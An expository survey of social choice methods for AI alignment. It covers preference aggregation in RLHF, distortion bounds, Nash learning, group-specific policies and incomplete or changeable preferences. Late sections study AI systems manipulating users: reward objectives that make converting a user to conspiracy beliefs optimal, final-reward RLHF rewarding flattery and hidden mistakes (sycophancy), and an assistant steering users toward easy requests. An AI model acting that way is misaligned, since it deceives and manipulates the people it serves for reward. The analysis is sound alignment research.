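Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the data and keeping the loss. In the example, nearly all the pairs differed by a whole unit of detail. If the differences between responses have the same length and point in all directions equally often, no feature can dominate as detail did, and they prove that a linear reward then respects unanimity under suitable assumptions. It can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. Real responses don't vary evenly in every direction, so a developer could only approximate these conditions by choosing or reweighting pairs.

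Ge and colleagues instead proposed a rule that builds a ranking from the top down without minimising a loss. Each position goes to the remaining response that wins the most majority contests, among those that a linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule respects both unanimity and consistent majorities, but it assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from some linear reward over the same features, which may not be true of people's actual rankings.

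Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. Suppose three responses have a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward must rank them in that order or its reverse, so it cannot put the middle one first, even if everyone prefers it. They therefore allow a correction, called slack, to each response's linear score. A linear program finds the smallest total slack for which the corrected scores respect every unanimous preference by a set margin. It also enforces the majority's preferences, after dropping enough of them to break any cycles. This always works, whatever the annotators prefer and however the developer chose the pairs. If the margin is small enough compared with the number of responses, the total slack never exceeds a constant, though some datasets need that much.

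But slack exists only for responses in the dataset, so a new response gets the linear score alone, which may break the axioms. A second program adds a penalty for comparisons that the linear part gets wrong, which increases the slack. On a dataset with separate labels from each annotator, the resulting linear reward had 16 per cent fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. This reduction is useful but falls far short of the program's guarantee for responses in the dataset.

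Richer features let a reward model tell more responses apart, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that such features also expose more disagreement. They divide the gap between a reward model's loss and the lowest possible loss into two parts: the information lost when the features don't distinguish different responses, and the error from fitting a single score per response to preferences that no such scores can reproduce.

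In their example, two thirds of annotators' choices favour the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. If the features make the first and third look the same, the reward model has to predict an even split between them instead of the observed two thirds for the third. If the features distinguish all three, the model has to fit the whole cycle. To match the data, the reward differences around the cycle would have to add up to 3 × log 2, or about 2.1, but they always add up to zero. The first part of the gap, which comes from responses the features can't distinguish, therefore shrinks as features become richer, while the second, which comes from cycles, can grow.

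This helps locate the error, but it doesn't justify preferring crude features. In the example, the best fit is a constant reward in both cases, so the total gap is the same. More generally, if data are unlimited and the scoring layer is flexible, adding a feature can't worsen the best fit, because the scoring layer can leave it unused. Dong and colleagues found that the total gap was often smallest at an intermediate number of features, both in simulations and in three datasets of human preferences. Limits in the data, training or scoring layer could explain why the gap grew beyond that point.

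Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to the single ranking that all these remedies aim for. If 50.1 per cent of people prefer one of two responses, RLHF without a KL penalty always gives that response, and a tiny shift in opinion would reverse the policy. Their first axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires the probability of each response to be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Their second limits manipulation, so that a group smaller than the whole population can't make its favourite response certain by misreporting its preferences.

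Letting a randomly drawn person choose would satisfy both, but pairwise data don't always determine how many people rank each response first. If half the annotators rank three responses a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b, but then nobody ranks a first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-place shares are consistent with the comparisons and build the policy from those. In this section's first example, only one set of shares is consistent. At most 55 per cent can rank a first, because only 55 per cent prefer it to b. At most 45 per cent can rank b first, and nobody can rank c first. The shares must add up to 100 per cent, so they are exactly 55 and 45.

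Kim and colleagues prove that their policy also respects unanimous preferences between single responses. A proportional policy can still leave everyone worse off than a compromise would. In the earlier example, Ana's favourite was A, Ben's was B and each valued C at 0.9. Choosing A and B half the time each gave both of them an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.9 from always choosing C. Strict proportionality would also give a dangerous answer to one user in twenty if 5 per cent of annotators liked it best, so it suits questions of taste or opinion better than questions with wrong answers. The method includes a setting that moves the policy towards a response that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if one exists, but this makes the policy less proportional.

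### Generalising from a sample of annotators

The Borda theorem assumes that the developer knows the true share of people who prefer each response. In practice, a reward model has to generalise from a few annotators to all of the system's users, and to new prompts and responses.

Suppose 55 per cent of a population rank the responses a, b, c and 45 per cent rank them b, c, a. A developer draws 40 people from it at random, about as many as worked on InstructGPT. In a vote between a and b, the sample will choose b, against the population's majority, 21 per cent of the time and tie another 10 per cent of the time. The Borda winner changes from b to a only if more than two thirds of the sample rank a first, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. Sensitivity to the sample is one more reason to compare rules before choosing one, though Borda is not always the less sensitive rule.

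Asking the same 40 people about more prompts doesn't reduce this kind of error, because it comes from who is in the sample. A standard statistical bound shows that 738 randomly drawn annotators are enough to estimate one pair's split to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. About 1,500 are enough to estimate all 45 pairs among ten responses at the same confidence and margin, if each person judges every pair. The number grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of pairs.

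In 2024, Tianyi Qiu proposed a general theory of this problem, called representative social choice, in which a group decides many issues using a finite sample of people and issues. Results from machine learning theory put a bound on how far the decision can differ from the one the whole population would reach. Qiu also proved impossibility theorems like Arrow's for this setting.

Such bounds require random sampling, so they don't apply to contractors whom a company hires for their availability and skill, however many it hires. The PRISM results showed how much the choice of raters can matter.

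### Choosing the rule openly

Every method in this section turns disagreement into a policy, and developers often choose one unintentionally. For example, keeping only majority labels replaces Borda with Copeland, and sampling more near-copies changes the votes each response receives. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a 2024 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that developers should make these choices deliberately, using results from voting theory about each rule, and should decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it.

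Voting theory can't identify a best rule, since reasonable axioms conflict. Publishing the aggregation rule could help people manipulate it, but a motivated group can work out that RLHF behaves like a Borda count anyway. If the rule isn't published, people whose preferences lose out can't object to it because they don't know about it.

A developer could also train a model to predict what share of people would prefer one response to another, then apply a voting rule to those predictions, as Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest. The reward model currently does both tasks at once. With the tasks separated, the developer could compare Borda with Copeland, or change the rule later, without collecting new data. This works only if the rule needs nothing beyond pairwise shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only such rule among those that award points for each position in a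 person's ranking. To count first choices, for example, a developer would have to ask each annotator to compare more than two responses.

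## How much average welfare is lost, and can other methods or feedback recover it?

Many voting rules need only the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair. Those shares don't determine average utility. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer response y to response y′ by 0.1 on a common scale, and the other 40 per cent prefer y′ by 0.9. The average then favours y′ by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. If instead the 60 per cent prefer y by 0.9 and the 40 per cent prefer y′ by 0.1, the average favours y by 0.50. If everyone reports their preference correctly, y wins by 60 to 40 in both cases.

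Mistakes provide some of the missing information, because people who barely care choose less consistently. With a choice precision β of 5, y gets 38 per cent of the votes in the first case and 74 per cent in the second, so the majority is right both times. But as Halpern and colleagues explain, vote shares are a reliable guide to the average only if the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the utility difference, and the logistic curve flattens out. At β = 5, a utility difference of 0.1 moves a person's choice probability 12 percentage points away from a half, while a difference of 1 moves it 49 points, so a preference ten times as strong has only about four times the effect on the vote.

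### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this flattening in *Distortion of AI Alignment* to build populations whose votes carry no information about average utility. The following example has many responses, one of which, called a, is special.

| | Utility of a | Utility of any other response |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of people | 1 | 0 |
| 80% of people | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.08 |

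At β = 5, the strong minority and the mild majority balance (the exact split is 19.9 to 80.1), so response a gets half the votes against every other response. The other responses also split evenly among themselves. With one vote per person, even unlimited data would look like coin flips, and no method could identify a. A method that guesses among many responses will nearly always choose a different one, giving average welfare of 0.08 instead of 0.20.

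The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and what the method achieves. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and that everyone chooses as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with the same β. If each person answers one question and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

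(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The example comes close to this limit, and reaches it as the majority's 0.1 shrinks towards zero.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower limit for every method | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

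The limits rise with β because more reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people prefer an option. RLHF's true worst case without a KL limit lies between the two columns, and for large β it is at least about β. Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences without a reward model, achieves the lower limit exactly.

These are worst cases, in which the groups balance so that the votes are uninformative. Typical populations may lose much less. The ratios also depend on where the utility scale puts zero. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the example leaves everyone's preferences the same but raises the averages from 0.20 and 0.08 to 0.70 and 0.58, so the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.2. VNM utilities have no natural zero, so a distortion of 2.5 is meaningful only if 0 stands for an outcome the developer can identify, such as a useless answer.

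### Why the upper limits hold

The proof traps the logistic curve between straight lines. Suppose a person's utilities are u for response x and v for response y. At β = 5,

0.49u − 1.25v ≤ P(x over y) − 0.5 ≤ 1.25u − 0.49v

The 1.25 is the curve's steepest slope, β/4, and the 0.49 is its average slope as the utility difference goes from 0 to 1. Because the inequalities are linear, they still hold when we average over people, with the vote share and the two responses' average utilities in place of the individual values.

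Nash learning looks for a policy that gets at least half the votes against every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. If such a policy has average utility U and the highest is U*, the right-hand inequality gives 0 ≤ 1.25U − 0.49U*, so U* is at most 1.25/0.49, or about 2.55, times U.

RLHF without a KL limit always gives the response with the highest Borda score. That response does at least as well as the best one against a random opponent, but it may lose to the best one head-to-head. The proof therefore has to compare both with the random opponent. This uses the inequalities twice, which squares the factor of about 2.53 to give 6.42.

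### What happens under a KL limit

Developers limit a policy's KL divergence from the base policy, and under such a limit RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. The following example, again with β = 5, adapts Gölz and colleagues' construction.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97.5% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 2.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
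| Votes against c | 3.0% | 3.1% | – |

Suppose c appears in the comparisons a thousand times as often as a or b. The rewards of a and b then depend almost entirely on how they do against c, so b gets the higher reward, although a would easily beat b. This matters only if the policy can't give c instead. Suppose the base policy gives a and b half the time each and c almost never, and the KL limit lets training shift probability between a and b but not make c common. RLHF then nearly always gives b, although a is worth almost eight times as much. At β = 10, with a worth 0.1 to the majority, a minority of one person in 5,000 is enough for this to happen, and a is worth 500 times as much as b.

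The example requires training comparisons that look very different from the model's own outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse the effect of this mismatch when training clips the rewards, and in their subtitle they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential case is therefore better evidence about where developers should collect comparisons than about RLHF in general.

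RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even at a fixed β if the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that this also applies to Chatbot Arena, which fits its scores the same way and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Nash learning keeps its guarantee under any KL limit, because the proof works for any set of policies that contains all mixtures of its members. The guarantee also holds when training uses a penalty λ instead of a limit, but it is then relative to the best policy that has moved no further from the base than the trained policy has.

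### Solving a majority cycle

In Mishra's example, majority preferences form a cycle, so if a policy always gives the same response, most people would prefer another. The maximal lottery avoids this by randomising. If we draw one response from it and one from any other policy, people prefer the lottery's response at least half the time.

To find it, let x, y and z be the probabilities of the three responses. X beats Y by a margin of 0.10 (55 to 45), Y beats Z by 0.50 and Z beats X by 0.40, so the lottery's average margins are:

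- against always giving X: 0.40z − 0.10y
- against always giving Y: 0.10x − 0.50z
- against always giving Z: 0.50y − 0.40x

None of these margins may be negative. A lottery also ties with itself, so the average margin, weighted by x, y and z, is zero. If all three responses have positive probability, each margin must therefore be zero. The first equation gives y = 4z and the second gives x = 5z. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery gives X 50 per cent of the time, Y 40 per cent and Z 10 per cent.

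In the Nash learning lottery, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. X gets the highest probability because Y beats Z by the largest margin, even though X has the lowest Borda score of the three. If people value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, the lottery has an average utility of 0.50. RLHF without a KL limit would always give Y, which has an average utility of 0.60. Nash learning therefore does worse than RLHF in this example, although its worst case is better.

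### How Nash learning trains a model

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a preference cycle. The developer then trains a policy to win as often as possible against an opponent that is also trained to win. The two are at a Nash equilibrium when neither can win more often by changing its own policy. This equilibrium is unrelated to the Nash product of people's gains. With a single prompt and no KL penalty, the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery.

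With a few known responses, a computer can solve these equations directly. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so it learns by self-play, in which its responses compete with those of its current or earlier versions. If it always switches to the best reply to its latest opponent, it can cycle without settling. The best reply to always giving X is Z, the best reply to Z is Y, and the best reply to Y is X again. In practice, both players also receive a KL penalty for moving away from the base policy, which guarantees exactly one equilibrium.

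Randomising between responses preserves some disagreement, but Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium randomises if and only if no response beats all the others. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote. Nash learning would always give the fourth, whatever the other 47 to 49 per cent of people want. With error-free voters, it would also always give y in the case that opened this section, however much the 40 per cent care.

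Near-copies are a problem for maximal lotteries too. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of a response doesn't affect the lottery, but adding a near-copy can change it, however close the copy is.

### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 per cent of the divisions produced a majority cycle. They also prove that, with three or more annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The chance that one response beats all the others falls towards zero, roughly as 1/√n for three annotators and n responses.

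The theorem is too weak to support their conclusion that reward models can't accurately represent human preferences. In their model, each response has a weight w, and an annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses in proportion to their weights. A random annotator therefore ranks response i above response j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Across the whole population, the majority always prefers the response with the larger weight, so there is no cycle unless weights are tied. The theorem's cycles arise because a fixed number of annotators rank a growing number of responses, many with nearly equal weights. A single cycle of three among thousands of responses also counts, even if the policy would never give any of those three.

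Arena comparisons of whole language models showed few cycles, though data on answers to a single prompt are scarce. The case for Nash learning therefore depends more on its distortion guarantee than on cycles. That case is mostly theoretical, and a trained network only approximates the equilibrium.

### Asking each person more

One vote per person doesn't record how strongly that person prefers a response, so a developer could ask each person more questions. This helps only if the method takes into account which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower limit on distortion still applies to the Borda count, maximal lotteries and any other method that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others.

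In the earlier example, where a fifth of people love response a, someone who compares a with two other responses chooses a both times with probability 0.31, if their errors are independent. For an ordinary response the probability is 0.25. Two answers per person therefore show that opinions about a are divided. But the probability would also be 0.31 if a fifth of people hated a and the rest mildly liked it, which would make a the worst response instead of the best. A third comparison distinguishes the two cases, since people choose a all three times with probability 0.24 if a few people love it and 0.19 if a few hate it.

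Some theorems need only two comparisons per person, but they assume more structure. Halpern and colleagues describe two such results, one by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Luise Ge and colleagues. Both assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the response's features. Under further mild conditions, two comparisons each are enough to identify how those weights vary across the population, which makes it possible to maximise average utility or a more egalitarian measure. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, while Ge and colleagues assume that people choose without error.

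Another option is to show people three responses and ask for the best. Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, such answers identify essentially everything in a model where each person has hidden utilities. In the example, people would choose a from a set of three 38 per cent of the time if a few love it, 36 per cent if a few hate it, and 33 per cent if it is like the others. These gaps are small, and telling 38 from 36 would take a few thousand answers. (The calculation assumes that choices among three follow Luce's rule, which the attraction effect can violate.)

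Response times could reveal how strong a preference is without extra questions. In psychology's standard model of quick choices, evidence builds up at a rate proportional to the utility difference until it reaches a threshold, so close decisions take longer. At β = 5, the model implies that a choice with a utility difference of 0.1 takes on average more than twice as long as one with a difference of 0.9. In the 60 to 40 vote, slow choices by the majority and quick ones by the minority would suggest that the minority cares more. Federico Echenique and colleagues have developed methods that use such data. But the time an annotator spends on two long answers also includes reading, fact-checking and interruptions, which a developer would have to separate from the time spent deciding.

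### The sign estimator

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues needs only one comparison per person, but it makes an assumption about how people differ. Instead of minimizing the logistic loss, it fits scores that contradict as few of the recorded choices as possible. For each pair, it therefore favors the option that most people chose.

The majority chooses the response with the higher average utility if people's utility differences between the two responses are spread symmetrically around the average difference. Suppose the average difference is zero. For every person who prefers the first response by some amount, another prefers the second by the same amount, so each response gets half the votes. If we raise everyone's utility for the first response by the same amount, everyone becomes more likely to choose it, and it wins a majority. This holds for any β.

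RLHF can get the average wrong even under this symmetry, because of how it weights people. Aouad and colleagues show that when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's utilities. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is their chance of choosing the first response. Someone who favors one response 60 to 40 in every pair has a weight of 0.24, and someone who favors one 99 to 1 has a weight of about 0.01. Under this formula, doubling someone's already large utilities roughly halves their weight, so their influence levels off instead of disappearing, although Aouad and colleagues say that people with extremely strong preferences end up ignored.

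Symmetry fails in the cases that most worry critics of RLHF, where a minority cares much more than the majority. Aouad and colleagues give the example of a population in which 70 per cent of people prefer an option by 1 and the rest prefer the alternative by a larger amount. If that amount is 4, the average preference favours the alternative by 0.5, yet RLHF picks the option. The sign estimator would too, because the option wins 52 per cent of the votes.

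One test compared RLHF with the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini simulated each one from a real person's answers to a long survey, and gave the persona's probability of preferring one chatbot answer to another for 43,834 pairs. Each persona's utilities were estimated from these probabilities as a weighted sum of features, and the average across personas was treated as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, RLHF's estimated weights pointed 63 degrees away from the true average, and the sign estimator's pointed 41 degrees away. RLHF ranked about 13 per cent of pairs differently from the true average, and the sign estimator fewer than 8 per cent. The sign estimator did better even though the simulated population didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, which is encouraging. But the personas differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical question, and real people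 may differ more, and less symmetrically.

The method's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, whereas most standard estimators need four times as much. The exact number of errors is also too hard to minimise at scale, so the team used a smooth approximation that becomes steeper during training.

### Serving groups differently

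All these methods produce a single policy for everyone, and that restriction causes some of the loss. Suppose half of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. No single policy can achieve average welfare above 0.5, but a system that could identify each user's group could give everyone their preferred response and achieve 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to systems that know something about their users. The developer lists groups in advance, which may overlap. The algorithm keeps a policy for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' policies. Each comparison from a user updates all of those policies.

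With enough data, the distortion limit for the population under Nash learning also applies to each group, measured against the best single policy for that group. If members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the system to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The limits hold even if group membership is uninformative about preferences, but then grouping doesn't improve the worst case.

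The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a useful guarantee for small groups requires many more users. Suppose there are four responses, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5, and a million comparisons in which the algorithm chooses which responses to show. For a group containing a fifth of users, the theorem then guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that no single policy would beat the learned one by more than about 55 to 45 within the group.

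Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on two sets of ratings, treating the ratings as utilities. In the first, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, while playing people with different backgrounds and tastes. Each simulated voter made one error-free comparison. The results show the distortion for whichever group did worst:

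| Method | Coffee ratings | Ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| One policy per group, mixed for each user | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With error-free choices, β is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Yet even ordinary Nash learning had a distortion of only 1.28 for the group of coffee drinkers it served worst, which is the best sign here that typical losses are far below the worst cases. Nash learning still served that group worse than choosing a coffee at random would have, although it raised average utility across the whole population. When Brodkey and colleagues added errors with β = 4, the figures for coffee were 1.09 and 1.27.

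The coffee groups were chosen by judgement after a look at a reserved part of the ratings, and some had tastes that differed from the average. The gains may therefore be smaller for groups a developer would pick without such data. Each study also covered a single choice among a few fixed options, and neither trained a language model.

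## What if preferences are incomplete, changeable or the wrong target?

Most methods for learning people's values assume that each person has a single utility function, which stays the same while the system learns and acts on it. Someone with a preferential gap, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, has no such function. A set of utility functions can represent their preferences instead.

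### A set of utilities instead of one

Suppose Hugo has two job offers, one in a city and one in a village. The city job is worth 10 for his career and 4 for his family life, while the village job is worth 6 for his career and 7 for his family life. He has no settled way of weighing career against family, so he ranks one option above another only if it does better on both scales. He therefore can't rank the two jobs. A small bonus would raise the city job to 10.1 and 4.1. Hugo prefers the city job with the bonus to the one without it, but he still can't rank it against the village job, just as an extra dollar didn't settle the choice between the egg and the album.

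Aumann began the study of incomplete preferences in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a counterpart to the VNM theorem. Suppose a person's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, but not necessarily completeness. Then there is a set of utility functions such that the person ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility.

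The proof is geometrical. By independence, whether Hugo would accept X in place of Y depends only on how the swap changes the probability of each outcome. If he accepts two such changes, he also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of either. The acceptable changes therefore form a cone, and continuity means the cone includes its edges. Any such cone can be formed by a set of flat cuts through its tip. Each cut corresponds to a utility function and keeps only the changes that don't lower that function's expected value. If Hugo's preferences were complete, he would accept every change or its reverse, so one cut, and therefore one utility function, would be enough.

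Adding weighted averages of Hugo's two scales to the set makes no difference, since an option that does better on both scales does better on any average of them. To complete his ranking, he would have to choose one average. The village job ranks higher if family gets more than 4/7 of the weight.

Hugo's numbers for the city and village jobs are the same as Ana and Ben's for the train and the coach. Formally, a person with a gap in their preferences is like a committee that ranks two options only when its members agree.

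### What becomes of Harsanyi's theorem

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) allows each member, and the group, to have a set of utility functions. If the group ranks X at least as high as Y whenever every member does, then under a technical condition each of the group's functions is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set, plus a constant, with no negative weights. Pareto indifference alone requires only that the group be indifferent whenever every member is, so it lets the group count one of a member's functions in that member's favour and another against.

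The group's ranking can be complete even if its members' rankings aren't. Suppose Hugo's partner Iris values the city job at 7 and the village job at 5, and the couple add their utilities with equal weights. The city job wins by 17 to 11 if they use Hugo's career scale, but the village job wins by 12 to 11 if they use his family scale. Harsanyi's sum still works with either scale, but anyone who builds a single reward function for the couple has to settle a comparison that Hugo left unsettled.

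A group's ranking can also be incomplete even when each member's ranking is complete. Ana and Ben's choice depended on k, the factor that put Ben's utilities on Ana's scale. If they agree only that k is between 1 and 2, they can't rank the train against the coach, because the train ranks higher at k = 1 and the coach at k = 2. Both rank above staying at home for every k in that range, so the group can still rule that option out.

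Danan and colleagues note that sets of utilities can also describe people whose preferences are complete but only partly known. This matters for value learning because a system that has seen few of a person's choices has only partial information about their preferences. Asking more questions would narrow a set that represents the system's ignorance, but Hugo's gap would remain however many questions he answered.

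McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness*, drop continuity as well as completeness and allow infinite populations. Harsanyi's conclusion still holds almost unchanged if a utility can be a list of numbers rather than a single number. With such lists, a person can put survival first and use convenience only to break ties, which continuity rules out.

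### Acting with gaps

A system that keeps the gap in Hugo's preferences still needs a rule for choosing on his behalf. Allowing every option that no other option beats on both scales is too weak a rule. Suppose he has a third offer, in a suburb, worth 7.5 for his career and 5 for his family. Neither of the other jobs beats it on both scales, but a coin toss between the city and the village is worth 8 and 5.5, which beats the suburb on both. A better rule allows only options that come first under some weighting of the scales. This excludes the suburb, and the system can then ask Hugo to choose between the city and the village.

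When a system makes a series of choices, it also has to keep track of the options it has turned down, as in Thornley's reply to the money-pump argument. Tan and colleagues cite work by Petersen that develops this reply into a formal choice rule.

Tan and colleagues also want to use gaps in an assistant's preferences to stop it from steering its users. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 10 for handling an easy request well and 4 for a hard one. If it maximises total reward, it has a reason to talk people into asking for easy things. They propose that the assistant should rank possible futures only when those futures contain the same requests at the same times. It would then try to do well at whatever people ask, without preferring some requests to others.

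This removes the incentive to steer people, but it may also leave the assistant unable to rank answers by quality. Almost any good answer changes what a user is likely to ask next. If two answers differed even slightly in how likely they made each possible request, they would be unranked, and the assistant would need a further rule to prefer the better one. Having no preference between requests also gives it no reason to avoid influencing them by accident. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preference gaps into systems at scale.

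### When the system can change what people want

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order a burger. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a case like this to ask which preferences a system should serve when a person's preferences change. Pitis's agent, whose tastes changed over ten days, raised a similar question, but its tastes changed on their own, whereas an AI assistant can influence the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

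Their model adds one element to the usual states, actions and rewards. The person has a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as tastes, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Most of the objectives they compare add up

R_θ(state, action, next state)

over all steps, and differ in which θ they use at each step. Treating θ as part of the state doesn't avoid this choice.

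In the main example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories or do nothing. The user initially rates seeing a theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates the next at +100, but he returns to his original views if the system stops. If the system scores each step by his rating at the time, and doing nothing is worth 0, showing him n theories in a row scores −100 + 100(n − 1). Over three or more steps, the system therefore gets the highest total score by converting him.

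Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings with two reward functions and one irreversible change between them. If a system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than without it, causing the change is optimal over a long enough period, however much reward the system loses at first.

Planning only one step ahead would remove the incentive to convert this user, but it can create other incentives, such as one to show clickbait. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

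Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that the changed person approves of |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable |
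| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping preferences improve, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided that the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Forbids helpful change and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Can reward clickbait and limits what the system can do |
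| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

The final-reward objective is worse than the real-time one in the conspiracy example. It favours converting the user even if only one step remains, because once he believes the conspiracy, he approves of what the system did. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF for chatbots resembles this objective, since annotators judge a response after reading it. A response can then score well by flattering them or hiding its mistakes. The comparison depends on simplifying assumptions, but it fits the sycophancy researchers have observed in language models.

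Using the initial reward function seems safer, because the system gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by. But if the user was a believer at the start, the system keeps him one, and converts him back if he changes his mind. The objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, though he rates every later step at −10.

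ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the most cautious objective that Carroll and colleagues propose. A policy qualifies if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as high as doing nothing. The system then chooses a qualifying policy that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This treats the person's possible selves like Hugo's two scales, and the system acts only when they agree. A maths tutor might pass this test if every version of the pupil would rather know more maths.

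But the rule gives a veto even to selves that only manipulation could produce. If the tutor could turn the pupil into someone who despises maths, that possible self could block the lessons, even though nobody intends to create it. As a system becomes more persuasive, it could create more such selves, so the rule allows it to do less.

Rewards alone don't determine whether an influence is good. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same rewards. For example, the system might encourage someone to exercise, which they hate at first but love once they are used to it. The rewards could be exactly those of the conspiracy example, yet many people would want the system to go ahead.

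Eight objectives fail in toy examples, but this doesn't prove that every objective must fail. Carroll and colleagues suggest one extension, letting people evaluate changes in their own preferences. Someone could then welcome being persuaded to exercise but reject being tricked into it. To apply that distinction, a system would need to know why a person's preferences had changed.

### The case against preferences as the target

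Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that an AI system should try to learn those values and reasons. Suppose Ana prefers the train to the coach. She may want more legroom, or she may want to pollute less. Her choices are the same either way, but if the coach company buys electric coaches, only the second reason gives her cause to reconsider. A system that has learned only her ranking can't predict what she would want after that change.

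A designer could instead give the system a utility function over features such as legroom and emissions. Tan and colleagues think this helps but oversimplifies many values. Judging whether an action was helpful, for instance, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. They suggest modelling a choice in three stages, in which the person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where they are willing to, and then decides. The weighing can leave gaps like Hugo's. A large neural network might learn to do all this and still output one score, so the complexity of values isn't a decisive objection to reward models. A stronger objection is that a single score doesn't show the reasons and trade-offs behind it.

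They also deny that rationality requires anyone to maximise expected utility, partly because completeness is disputed and partly because maximising can take too much computation. They cite a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can make choices that satisfy the axioms in a practical amount of time, so agents with those functions have to approximate. Coherent aims can also be terrible, as Andrews pointed out about language models.

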